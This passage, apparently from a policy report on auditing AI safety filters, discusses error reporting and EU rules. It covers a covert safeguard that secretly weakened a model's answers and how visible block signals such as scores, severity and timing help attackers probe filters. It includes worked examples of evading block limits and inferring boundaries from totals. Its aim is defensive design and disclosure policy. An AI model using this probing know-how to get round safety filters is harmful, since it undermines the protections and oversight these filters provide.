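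A later chapter of the card gives the figure that is easiest to misread, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of these requests through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions. Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards, so the rates leave out anything the filter would block. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% on the same API test, even though it launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries.

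The same caution applies to OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the model got better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI is right to report these together, but the claim is about how the model responds, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how many requests a filter will block.

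Readers should also keep dated copies of reports. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the alignment section six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. A change log at the top of the card lists the revisions. Without a change log, two people could quote different versions of a report and each think the other was wrong.

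### What EU law asks platforms to report

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that carry or store users' content, such as social networks and hosting services, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Small companies are exempt. A company that uses automated moderation must describe the system and its precise purposes, give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and list any safeguards. Article 42 applies to platforms that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Companies began reporting on common templates in 2026, which makes it easier to compare platforms over the same period and categories.

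Article 15 doesn't define accuracy, and the choice of formula can greatly change the result. The filter made 500 wrongful blocks and 10 misses in the hypothetical month, and the vendor overturned 48 blocks on appeal.

| Possible entry | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all decisions | (190 + 999,300) ÷ 1,000,000 | 99.95% |
| Accuracy of blocks | 190 ÷ 690 | 28% |
| Error rate of blocks, from labels | 500 ÷ 690 | 72% |
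| Error rate of blocks, from successful appeals | 48 ÷ 690 | 7% |
| Successful appeals per request | 48 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

A company could defend any of these as a measure of accuracy or error. The first, overall accuracy, is the most flattering and the least useful. A filter that never blocked anything would be right about all 999,800 requests that didn't violate the rules and score 99.98%, higher than the real filter. Overall accuracy is nearly worthless whenever violations are rare, on social media as much as in AI.

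Like any overturn rate, the entries based on appeals treat every block that nobody appealed as correct, so a company's reported error rate would fall if it made appeals harder to file. The second and third entries contain the same information, and both need random samples and human labels, which cost more than counting appeals.

The language breakdown is worth copying for AI filters. A filter could have a low overall miss rate and still miss most forbidden requests in Hungarian, and a deployer in Budapest couldn't tell that from the average.

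It is less clear how far these duties apply to AI chatbots. The law's categories cover search engines and services that carry or store what users supply, but a chatbot's answers come from the vendor's own model. Some chatbot features do fit these categories. Anthropic files a report on certain aspects of Claude.ai, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million at which a search engine can be designated as very large. But even a full report on a search feature would leave out the API traffic that deployers depend on.

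### Reporting misses as YouTube does

Platforms can most easily meet Article 15's request for error rates by reporting wrongful removals, because they can list the posts they removed. YouTube's violative view rate instead estimates the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules, including videos its systems haven't caught. YouTube takes a random sample of views, has reviewers judge the videos, and calculates a range for the whole site. When it introduced the measure in 2021, it estimated the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16–0.18%.

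Counting views instead of videos gives more weight to videos that many people saw, so a video that YouTube removes after ten views barely affects the rate. An answer from an AI model usually has one reader, so the nearest equivalent is misses per million answers delivered. In the hypothetical month, that would be 10 ÷ 999,310, or about 10 per million.

The number of misses per million answers indicates how much forbidden help is reaching people, while the miss rate, the share of forbidden requests that the filter misses, indicates how well the filter works. A report needs both because the first number can change even when the filter doesn't. If the vendor gained another million harmless requests, misses per million answers would halve, although the filter would still miss 5% of forbidden requests. A wave of attackers could raise the number tenfold.

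Misses are far rarer among AI answers than on YouTube, so a vendor can't estimate its miss rate by copying YouTube's random sample. It has to make the estimate with a second detector and check it against sealed test cases.

YouTube's measure also shares a weakness with the vendors' figures, because YouTube writes the rules, chooses the reviewers and publishes the result. YouTube warned at the start that the rate could rise after a policy update, while its systems learned to catch newly banned content. A narrower policy would lower the rate, so each figure needs to be published with the date of the policy it was measured against.

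### A one-page report for an AI filter

The template below uses figures from the hypothetical month. It gives estimates with ranges, since a real vendor wouldn't know the true numbers, 500 and 10. Every rate appears with the counts or sample behind it, so a reader can recalculate it.

A vendor might prefer to leave out the false positive rate for the most affected customers and the upper figure for misses. Without these two entries, a reader would see only the average false positive rate, and the 5% miss rate would look much more certain than it is.

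| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and scope | One calendar month, all customers and platforms |
| Filter and policy | One filter version and one policy throughout, both with dates |
| Unit | Single request, with retries counted separately |
| Excluded | Model refusals, account restrictions, later turns sent straight to a fallback model |
| Requests inspected | 1,000,000 |
| Blocks | 690 (0.069%): 368 biology, 276 cybersecurity, 46 other |
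| Standard of error | The vendor's written policy; deliberate blocks of allowed content count as wrongful |
| Wrongful share of blocks | 72% (64–79%), from 150 blocks sampled at random within each category |
| False positive rate | 0.050% (0.044–0.054%) of allowed requests |
| Most affected customers | Biology software: 3%, compared with 0.02% for everyone else |
| Confirmed misses | 8, from 1,000 passed requests that a second detector flagged; miss rate at least 4% |
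| Estimated misses | 10 (5% of forbidden requests), or 48 (20%) if both detectors overlook the same requests |
| Misses per million answers | About 10, or 48 on the same assumption |
| Sealed test cases | 20 of 400 got through: 5% (3.3–7.6%) |
| Appeals against blocks | 60 decided: 48 overturned, 12 upheld; none pending |
| Who measured | Vendor: log counts, second detector and appeals. Outside reviewers: all labels |
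| Change since last report | None given, as this is the first; the next will run both filters on the same stored requests |
| Corrections | None so far; later ones will appear here with their dates |

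## What attackers gain when blocks are visible

People outside the vendor can check such a report only if every intervention leaves a record. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that customers could not see. Anthropic said it hid the safeguard for security, because people can probe a filter whose blocks they can see. It reversed the decision within two days, but the security argument still needs testing because it applies to every signal a vendor might return with a block.

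### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters notified users when a weaker model took over. Another safeguard, for requests about building the most advanced language models, notified nobody. Ready (2026), a software developer, drew attention to the paragraph describing it in a 319-page system card in a launch-day post, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) quotes the techniques Anthropic listed for the safeguard. It could rewrite the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction), or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how the model answers. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

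In the hypothetical month of a million requests, that would be 300 weakened answers and 690 blocks. An auditor who saw the whole month only as customers see it would count the 690 blocks but miss the 300 weakened answers, which are 30% of all interventions.

A backlash began within hours. The next day, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a log at the front.

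The company also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduces. The argument has three steps:

1. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to get right.
3. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it catches fewer harmless requests.

Hiding the safeguard therefore let Anthropic launch quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic gave up this conclusion because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why, but it did not withdraw any of the three steps leading to it.

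### Whether hiding a safeguard prevents probing

A visible block makes probing easier because each request reliably shows an attacker whether the filter catches it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a vendor is "handing everyone an oracle" when it announces each switch of model.

But people can also detect a hidden safeguard if they can measure the quality of the answers. Suppose Fable 5 normally completes 80% of a certain kind of task, and 60% when the safeguard weakens it. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed in each group is

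n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is about 78. Someone would need roughly 80 attempts at the suspicious task and 80 at an equally hard task that the safeguard ignores, to learn what a visible block reveals in one.

That is a real obstacle, but less so for the safeguard's intended targets, organisations that build frontier models, because they routinely run comparisons like this. A startup with one broken training script sees one strange answer and has no reason to ask for 159 more.

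People can also learn about hidden interventions in other ways. Anthropic disclosed this one in the system card, so the people it targeted could read about it on launch day. Leaving it out of the card would have protected it for longer, but Anthropic would then have been secretly weakening a product that customers pay for, which even its defenders weren't arguing for.

### Whether a visible safeguard has to block more

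Attackers who can see blocks sometimes get through. According to Mowshowitz, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get one forbidden cybersecurity answer out of the new model, and two days to extend the attack to multi-step work. But a filter can still be effective when its blocks are visible. The red-teamers in the study by Cunningham and colleagues made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. So a visible safeguard probably has to be stronger than a hidden one, but vendors can build one that is fairly strong.

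It is less certain that this leads to more wrongful blocks. If the vendor keeps the same classifier, it can catch more attacks only by widening the safety margin, which also blocks more legitimate requests. A better classifier may avoid that tradeoff. For example, Fable 5.1 blocked defensive coding less often than Fable 5 did and resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well.

Building that better classifier takes time, so Anthropic accepted more wrongful blocks in exchange for an earlier launch. It comes close to admitting this in the revised system card, where it wrote that it had put "robustness and coverage" first to launch Fable sooner and would work on precision afterwards. When it dropped the hidden safeguard, it also warned that users might see more false positives for a while.

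Three months later, the visible version seems to have become fairly precise. Anthropic lists frontier model development among the categories where it measured "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. It gives no rate, and so little traffic falls in this category that the volume of errors would be low at almost any accuracy. Still, if the claim is roughly right, visibility caused some extra blocks for honest users for only one summer.

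### What hiding costs honest customers

Ready objected on practical grounds. Ready runs a travel app with its own trained components for ranking search results, so some of the work resembles what AI labs do. If Claude gave bad advice on one of these components, Ready would have had "no way of knowing" whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had weakened the answer. A visible block would have been annoying, but Ready could have switched models and carried on.

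Hiding an intervention also removes nearly everything an audit depends on. A deployer can't log what it can't see, reviewers can't label it, and the user can't appeal it. Benchmark scores become harder to interpret, because a tester can't separate tasks the safeguard affected from tasks the model failed on its own. Mowshowitz notes that many people confidently claimed the true figure was far above 0.03%. They had no evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic had evidence against them.

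The vendor loses information too when interventions are hidden. Users can't complain about interventions they don't know about, so the engineers have to find the wrongful ones themselves.

There is a serious case for hiding the safeguard. If it really touched only 0.03% of traffic, most customers were better off with it than with a broad visible filter, and Mowshowitz concedes that, judged by outputs alone, it was the most user-friendly option compatible with Anthropic's aims. But he argues that a visible safeguard would do less damage even if it triggered ten times as often. In the hypothetical month, this means 3,000 open fallbacks instead of 300 weakened answers. If the same share of both were mistakes, hiding would be better only if an unexplained bad answer did a user less than ten times as much harm as an open fallback. An open fallback may delay a user by a few minutes, because another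 capable model answers, whereas a user can easily lose a day to a subtly bad answer about a training pipeline.

Even that comparison leaves out users who were never affected but start to worry that they were. Mowshowitz imagines 3% of queries coming from people who worry about sabotage, which would be 30,000 requests in the month. The number is a guess, but the effect is plausible, and a vendor cannot reassure these people while the safeguard is hidden.

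Making the restriction visible could not satisfy critics who objected to the restriction itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether, and some critics quoted by Goldman objected to a leading AI company restricting AI research by others. Visibility did answer a narrower complaint from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic didn't use an ordinary classifier that openly downgrades these requests. Two days later he credited Anthropic for making that change, though he added that it did not fully repair the broken trust. A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* likewise called a refusal or an error code "fair enough", but not a hidden change that could damage the user's code.

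### The rerouted Codex requests

OpenAI had faced similar complaints four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on February 5, warned that OpenAI's new classifiers might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted them, but did not mention switching models.

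A week later, a developer on a paid plan noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2, an older model, was answering. The resulting forum thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes a comment that the rerouting came back even after the user verified their identity with OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 because it was less capable at cyber work. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". A test version of its command-line tool already showed users a notice of the switch, and the company planned to add the notice to its other products within days. Users complained of false triggers, and one, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, accused the company of locking people out with them. Neither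 the complaints nor OpenAI's reply gives a rate of false triggers.

This differs from the Fable 5 case. OpenAI's account suggests that the notices were late, not that it meant to keep the switch secret. The name of the model that answered was in the logs all along, so a deployer that recorded it could have counted every rerouted request. Logs would not have helped in the Fable 5 case, because the same model answered under the same name.

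The Codex checks also worked mostly on accounts. Once OpenAI had flagged an account, a switch to GPT-5.2 revealed little about the particular request, which frustrated honest developers but also limited what attackers could learn. OpenAI planned to check each request instead in most cases. That is fairer to a developer who asks one odd-looking question, but it also lets everyone, including attackers, learn more from each switch.

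### What a filter's answers reveal

Researchers have studied this problem since long before chatbots. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek considered a spammer who can send test messages to a spam filter and see which ones it blocks. They pointed out that the spammer only needs to find one message that gets through and still does most of what the spammer wanted, which is possible without reconstructing the whole filter. A filter's exposure is therefore best measured by how many tests the spammer needs to find such a message. For some simple classifiers, they proved that this number grows only moderately with the number of features the filter uses.

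Yes-or-no feedback can be all an attacker needs to evade a classifier, given enough queries. The proofs of this don't apply directly to a modern AI filter, because an attacker chooses the words of a request but not the thousands of activations that the classifier reads. But a signal is still more dangerous the more it reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

Scores reduce the number of requests an attacker needs because each score contains more information than a yes or no. If a filter can return k different replies, one reply conveys at most log₂ k bits. A yes or no conveys at most 1 bit, a rating with four levels at most 2, and a score from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 at most 6.7. In practice the gap is wider, because nearly all requests that are far from passing get the same "no". If 99% of replies are "no", a reply conveys only 0.08 bits on average. Scores still vary among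 these requests. If the filter blocks everything above 0.50, it blocks a request that scores 0.98 and one that scores 0.71, but only an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the second came much closer to passing.

Experiments on commercial services also suggest that confidence scores help attackers more than yes-or-no replies do. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues made near-perfect copies of several kinds of model through services that returned confidence scores. Leaving out the scores made copying harder but did not prevent it. Copying an entire model is more ambitious than finding one request that passes, so the experiments don't show how much a score would help against a safety filter.

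### Ranking the signals

In the table, the customer can already see whether the filter blocked a request, and the other signals are listed roughly from least to most useful to an attacker. The order is a judgement about how much each signal would shorten an attacker's search, because filters and attackers differ too much for a single measured ranking.

| Signal | What it adds for an attacker | Added risk |
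|---|---|---|
| Broad category, such as biology | Which filter acted, usually on a topic that the attacker chose | Low |
| Fixed explanation for each category | Nothing beyond the category | Low |
| Stage (question or answer) | Which of the two to change | Moderate |
| Timing | Possibly, that a request which passed came close to a block | Moderate, because the signal is noisy |
| Severity in a few levels | Roughly how far the request is from the boundary | High |
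| Numeric score | How far, in fine steps, after every attempt | Very high |
| Specific explanation that names the offending passage | What to change | Very high |

Showing an attacker the category of a blocked request is nearly harmless, because someone who asks for malware already knows that the request concerns malware. The category reveals slightly more when the request is disguised, since a `bio` label on a question presented as cooking shows that the filter recognised the subject. The risk of finer labels depends on how the vendor divides them. Splitting biology into virology and toxicology would give attackers little extra information. Labelling each block "prohibited", "high-risk", "low-risk" or "benign", as in Anthropic's July list, would help auditors enormously, but it would also effectively give attackers a severity rating.

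The stage matters less for a filter like Anthropic's, which reads the question and answer together. Customers can also partly infer the stage, because if an answer breaks off in the middle, something in it changed the filter's verdict.

Timing is the only signal here that a vendor can give away by accident. When OpenAI's system pauses an answer for an extra check and then clears it, an attacker may infer from the delay that the request passed narrowly, which a yes-or-no reply would not reveal. Ordinary changes in server speed hide much of this, and a vendor can hide more by varying the wait or by sometimes running the slower check on requests that don't need it. On Anthropic's API, the response also starts late when a fallback model takes over before any output, because the declined attempt comes first. That delay is harmless because the response already records the switch.

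Severity ratings and scores are more dangerous on requests that pass than on requests that are blocked, because an attacker can tell from them that the next step may fail. Deployers also want this information most when setting thresholds. Microsoft, Google and Amazon return it for filters against insults or violence, where a determined user gains little from getting one more offensive sentence out of a model. Returning the same ratings from a filter against biological weapons would carry a much larger risk for a similar benefit.

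A specific explanation could help a person working by hand as much as dozens of scores, because it shows what to change as well as how close the attempt came to passing. An automated attacker may gain more from the score, since a program can compare numbers with little compute. No vendor should return either for its most dangerous categories. OpenAI gave outside testers its safety reasoner's written reasoning under controlled conditions, which is the right way to share it.

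### Slowing down probing while blocks stay visible

A vendor can also leave blocks visible but make it hard to collect many of them, most simply by limiting requests. Anthropic counts blocked requests against a customer's ordinary rate limits, but those limits have to be high enough for large businesses, so they barely slow an attacker who sends short requests.

A limit on blocks is better targeted, because most honest users see very few. At the hypothetical month's average rate, someone who sends 100 allowed requests a day is wrongly blocked about once every 20 days. If the vendor reviews any account with 20 or more blocks in a day, an attacker who stays at 19 a day would need more than 5,000 days to collect 100,000 blocks.

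The line also catches the customers who suffer most from a bad filter. The biology-software company in the example has 300 wrongful blocks a month, or 10 a day. If these came at random, it would have about a 10% chance of reaching 20 on at least one day of the month. Real blocks cluster, so the chance would be higher. A vendor that restricts such an account automatically would be wrongly restricting a customer it had already wrongly blocked. It should have a person review the account before acting, and treat a high count partly as a sign that the filter may be wrong.

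The estimate of 5,000 days is also for a single account. With 50 accounts, the attacker would need just over 100 days, so the limit only works if the vendor can tell that the accounts belong together. Shared payment details, network addresses or near-identical requests can suggest a link, but all of these produce mistakes, for instance when a whole university uses one network. Zero data retention also makes it harder to compare the text of requests. A vendor could keep only a hash of each request, as Anthropic does for about an hour to route conversations after a fallback, but a hash only matches exact repeats, so it would miss the reworded requests that matter most in probing.

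OpenAI uses thresholds of this kind for its cyber models. It can suspend a single end user, which protects honest deployers well. This protects less against an attacker who poses as a deployer and invents the user identifiers, so the vendor also has to monitor the whole account. Once a suspension starts, every request fails, so the errors no longer reveal where the filter's boundary lies.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. They work better against casual attackers, who won't hand over a passport to test a filter, than against organised groups, which can use other people's names. Anthropic said its safeguard on frontier model development was aimed mainly at foreign adversaries, and Mowshowitz says banning individual accounts is almost useless against them. Some honest users also can't or won't verify themselves, which is one reason OpenAI gave for moving away from checks on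 whole accounts.

Delaying each block achieves little by itself. A 10-second delay would add 11.6 days to 100,000 blocks run one after another, but less than three hours if an attacker ran 100 at a time. The biology company's users would wait a combined 50 minutes a month. Delays are more useful for information that nobody needs immediately, such as appeal decisions, which a vendor can release in batches.

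Finer topic categories would reveal little more to attackers, so using coarse ones does little to protect the vendor. But the auditor loses considerable detail, because ransomware and ordinary debugging fall under the same `cyber` label.

Of these measures, counting blocks across linked accounts seems the strongest, because it limits how many answers an attacker can collect, and probing requires many. There is little public evidence of how well it works. An attacker who needs only 50 blocks will also stay under any limit loose enough for an honest security company to work within, so vendors still need a filter that remains effective against someone who can see its decisions.

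### Charging for blocks

Anthropic also tries to disrupt large-scale probing by charging for some blocks. When a block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the category is biology, frontier model development, or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It doesn't charge if the category is cybersecurity or other harms, or if it gives no category. When a block comes mid-answer, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. Limiting the charge to categories with few false positives should mean that honest customers seldom pay for the filter's mistakes.

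The charge on a short probe is tiny. The blocked request in Anthropic's own example has 412 input tokens. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, according to Interconnects, so 100,000 such probes, all blocked before any output, would cost

100,000 × 412 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $412.

This cost would discourage a curious student or someone with a small prepaid balance, but not a criminal group or a rival company, and people who use stolen accounts don't pay at all. If all 198,000 attempts by Anthropic's red-teamers had been this short and had cost this much each, the total would have been about $816, or 47 cents for each of the 1,736 hours they worked.

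Attackers also pay for probes that pass, and these cost more than blocked ones. At $50 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer adds 2.5 cents to the 0.4 cents for the question. If half of the 100,000 probes passed, the attacker would owe about $1,456 for those, and charging for the blocked half would add $206, or 14%. The charge mainly stops attackers from getting the most informative failures for free.

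Honest customers can pay more than attackers because the price depends on the length of the request. An AI agent late in a long job may send 200,000 tokens of files and earlier messages with each step, so one wrongful block costs $2. If all 300 of the biology company's wrongful blocks were like this, it would owe $600, more than the attacker's bill for 100,000 short probes. Discounts for text the vendor has already cached would lower that figure, but the imbalance would remain. A vendor could correct it by refunding blocks it overturns on appeal, or by charging only after an account passes a certain number of blocks.

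The condition about false positives also leaves room for most charges to be wrong, because "low volumes" describes the number of mistakes and not their share of the charges. Suppose that in a month with a million requests, the filter blocks 300 about frontier model development, and 250 of those are harmless. The 250 mistakes are a low volume, only 0.025% of traffic, but they account for five out of six charges. The fair test for billing is the share of blocks that are wrong, which Anthropic doesn't publish for any of these categories.

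Cybersecurity isn't on the billing list, so Anthropic evidently doesn't consider the volume of wrongful blocks there low enough to include it. Anthropic says the list may change as it keeps measuring. A deployer can therefore save dated copies and treat the addition or removal of a category as a rough public signal that its errors have fallen or risen, without helping attackers.

### Signals that add little risk

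If customers can already see that a request was blocked, a vendor can also safely return a broad category, a fixed explanation, the name of the model that answered and a request ID. An attacker could guess most of this, and the ID is only a reference number.

A separate code for account restrictions would help auditors much more than attackers. An attacker can already detect a suspension by sending one harmless request and seeing it fail. Without the code, an auditor could mistake a week of suspended access for thousands of blocks.

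Disclosing the filter's version number is slightly riskier, because attackers can use it to see when to retry requests that failed before. They can already learn this by repeating old requests, just as a deployer can by resending a fixed set of harmless prompts. With the version number, a deployer can immediately check whether a sudden rise in blocks coincided with a new filter, which otherwise takes hundreds of test requests and a statistical comparison. Of all the fields that the large vendors leave out, this one is the most useful to auditors relative to how much it helps attackers.

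## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

Attaching a score to every block would make audits easy, but it would also make the filter easy to probe. Reporting only that a block occurred would protect the filter slightly better, but deployers couldn't tell a deliberate block from a mistake. A vendor can vary what it discloses by recipient, since a contracted auditor, a hospital laboratory and an anonymous new user need different data and pose different risks.

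### Four groups of recipients

The table divides recipients into four groups. "Every customer" includes any attacker who can pay for an account. Identified customers are deployers whose identity and line of work the vendor has checked. Vetted auditors work under contract and see material that would be dangerous if an attacker had it. The public gets error rates at fixed intervals.

| Item | Recipient | Delay | Error it makes measurable | Remaining risk |
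|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, with a separate code for account restrictions | Every customer | None | Block rate, and wrongful share after labelling | Confirms each failed probe |
| Broad category | Every customer | None | Wrongful share by topic | Shows that a disguise failed |
| Serving model | Every customer | None | Answers lost to fallbacks | Almost none |
| Request ID | Every customer | None | Disputed blocks, without duplicates | Almost none |
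| Filter version | Every customer | None, or up to two days during a repair | Jumps in blocks after an update | Tells attackers when to retry |
| Stage | Identified customers | None | Wrongful blocks caused by questions or by answers | Shows which of the two to disguise |
| Severity, as a count of blocks inside the safety margin | Identified customers | One week, rounded | Deliberate blocks of allowed content | Allows a slow search for the boundary |
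| Monitoring without blocking, as a preview of the next filter | Identified customers | Before the switch | Future wrongful blocks | Warns attackers which tricks will fail |
| Weekly totals, their own and those of similar customers | Identified customers | One week, with noise on pooled totals | Whether a jump affects one customer or many | May expose another customer |
| Scores | Vetted auditors | During the audit | How errors would change with the threshold | A leak would map the boundary |
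| Samples of passed traffic | Vetted auditors | During the audit | Misses | Private text and working attacks |
| Sealed tests | Vetted auditors | Limited feedback to the vendor | Miss rate on known cases | The filter may learn the cases |
| Overall error rates | Public | Three months | False positive rate, wrongful share, miss rate | Little |
| Miss rates by language or topic | Public | 90 days after the vendor learns of them | Uneven protection | Points to weak spots |

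The vendor should also publish its written policy, since nobody can label a block as correct or mistaken without one. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it listed what Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should and shouldn't block. Attackers can read the list too, but the activities it shows as permitted are ones Anthropic had already decided to allow.

### The placements open to dispute

A version label is most dangerous while a fix is being rolled out. Suppose a vendor closes a bypass on its own platform on Monday and on a cloud partner's platform on Wednesday. An attacker who sees two different labels can send the same requests to both platforms. Any request that only the new version blocks points to the bypass that still works on the partner's platform. Without labels, the attacker would have to run this comparison constantly to catch an update. But a deployer whose product breaks on Monday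 wants to know why that day. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to withhold the new label for up to two days during the rollout, then publish the exact time of the switch so that deployers can correct their logs.

Whether to disclose the stage at which a filter triggered is a close call. A deployer whose agent read fifty files before a block could skip searching those files if it knew that the filter had reacted to the answer. An attacker who knew this could leave the question unchanged and disguise only the answer. Every customer can already see whether output had begun, so the exact stage gives both only modestly more information. It should go to identified customers, mainly because the deployers who need it most run long agent jobs, and most of these deployers are businesses that can identify themselves.

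Disclosing severity ratings is more dangerous. The security company with 200 blocks in the hypothetical month wants to know how many fell inside the safety margin, because it could then ask the vendor to narrow the margin instead of reporting each block as a classifier mistake. But giving the company a rating for each block is risky even if the vendor has checked its identity, because someone may steal its key or an employee may be dishonest. The vendor could instead give it a weekly count of blocks inside the margin, which provides most of the information it wants without rating any single request. For filters against insults or ordinary violence, vendors can keep returning ratings on each request.

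Monitoring without blocking works for insults, but for biological weapons it would let the dangerous answer reach the user. A vendor can instead offer a preview by running the next version of the filter in the background on the customer's traffic, much as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment, while the old version still makes the decisions. The customer might learn that the new filter would have blocked 60 requests that passed last week, and could prepare its users or object. An attacker would learn early which tricks were about to fail, but would have learned this anyway on the day of the switch. The preview should leave out requests that the new filter would start to allow, since an attacker could learn from these which failed attempts are worth saving. Vendors should skip the preview for urgent repairs.

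The objection to giving auditors samples of passed traffic is more serious, because the samples contain other people's private conversations and every real miss in them is a working example of how to beat the filter. But without this access, the public would have to trust the vendor's own account of the miss rate. The vendor can limit the danger by letting only a few auditors read the text, on the vendor's own systems, and take away only counts.

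Publishing miss rates by language can also help attackers. Suppose the filter misses 5% of forbidden requests in English and 40% in Hungarian. If each attempt has an independent chance of passing, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average in English but only 2.5 in Hungarian, so attackers who saw the rates would switch to Hungarian. Keeping the rates secret gives weak protection, though. An attacker could make five attempts in each of the EU's 24 official languages with only 120 requests, and at least one of the Hungarian ones would pass 92% of the time. Secrecy would also leave honest deployers in Hungary without a warning. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the same deadline would suit a filter's weak spots.

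### Delay, rounding and minimum counts

Delaying the release of weekly totals slows an attacker's search, as delaying appeal decisions does, but some totals may still be unsafe to release because an attacker who plans a question carefully may be able to answer it from an exact total.

Suppose an attacker with a stolen account writes 133 versions of a forbidden request, ordered from nearly harmless to openly dangerous. The attacker sends 19 a day to stay below a limit of 20, and the filter blocks them all. If each block came with a severity rating, the attacker could find where the safety margin ends in eight requests by repeatedly halving the range. With an exact weekly total of blocks inside the margin, the attacker could find the same point after one week. A total of 52, for example, would mean that the margin ends after the 52nd version.

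Rounding the total to the nearest 20 leaves the attacker with about 20 possible positions. The attacker can narrow these down by adding requests known to fall inside the margin, so that the total sits near a rounding boundary. But each week yields only one yes-or-no answer, so the search takes about five more weeks. The vendor also has to count repeats of a request only once and watch for reworded copies. Otherwise, the attacker could send enough copies of each version to make a small difference show up despite the rounding.

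Honest customers can still get a fairly accurate total from rounded weekly figures. The security company had 120 blocks inside the margin that month, or about 28 a week. A weekly figure rounded to the nearest 20 can be wrong by up to 10, but if the true number varies from week to week, the errors partly cancel. Over 13 weeks, the typical error in the sum is about √13 × 20 ÷ √12 = 21 blocks, or 6% of the 364 expected.

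Minimum counts protect customers in tables that other people can read. Suppose the vendor publishes no number below 10, and the 46 blocks in the "other" category consist of 43 in English and 3 in Hungarian. The table leaves out the Hungarian row so that readers can't link those blocks to the vendor's only Hungarian customer. But anyone can work out the missing number by subtracting 43 from 46, so the vendor has to merge Hungarian with other languages or hide a second row too.

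### Noise on pooled totals

A deployer whose blocks double in a week would like to know whether similar companies saw the same thing. The vendor can give each of them the group's total, but a competitor that knew every other company's count could subtract those from the total to find the last one. If the vendor also published totals from a second detector whose verdicts it normally hides, an attacker could send 20 forbidden requests in a quiet week and check whether the total rose by 20 to learn whether the detector had caught them.

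Differential privacy, a standard technique for publishing statistics, deals with both problems by adding random noise. The vendor first limits how many blocks any account can contribute, then adds a random number whose typical size depends on that limit. With the commonly used Laplace noise,

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × c ÷ ε,

where c is the most blocks counted per account and ε is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, including or removing any one account can make a given published total at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely. With at most 20 blocks counted per account, the standard deviation is √2 × 20 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 57.

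That much noise matters less when the total is larger. If the true total is 69,000 blocks, the published figure would be within about 120 of it 95% of the time, an error of less than 0.2%. If the total is 60, the figure would be useless, and about one time in nine the vendor would publish zero or a negative number.

The limit per account can distort the total more than the noise does. In the hypothetical month, the biology company had at least 300 blocks and the security company had 200. Counting only 20 from each would remove at least 460 of the 690 blocks, leaving at most 230. The published total would then hide how much the filter affected the customers it blocked most. Raising the limit to 300 would keep their blocks in the count, but the noise would have a standard deviation of about 850, which is more than the total. A vendor of this size should have an auditor check the exact totals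 and report the rate for the most affected customers without naming them.

Repeated releases weaken the protection, because an attacker can average out the noise. In the simplest accounting, the parameters add up, so 52 weekly totals at 0.5 each come to 26 over a year, which gives almost no protection. To keep the year's sum at 2, the vendor would need about 0.04 per week, which would raise the standard deviation to about 735. For a vendor with 69,000 blocks a month, or about 16,000 a week, that is still under 5% of the weekly total. A smaller vendor should publish pooled totals once a quarter.

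### Limited feedback from sealed tests

Auditors also need to control what they tell the vendor. If the vendor's engineers learn the exact score on a sealed test after every small change, they can tune the filter to the test without seeing the cases. For example, they could keep a change that lowers the number of misses from 20 to 19 and drop one that raises it to 21.

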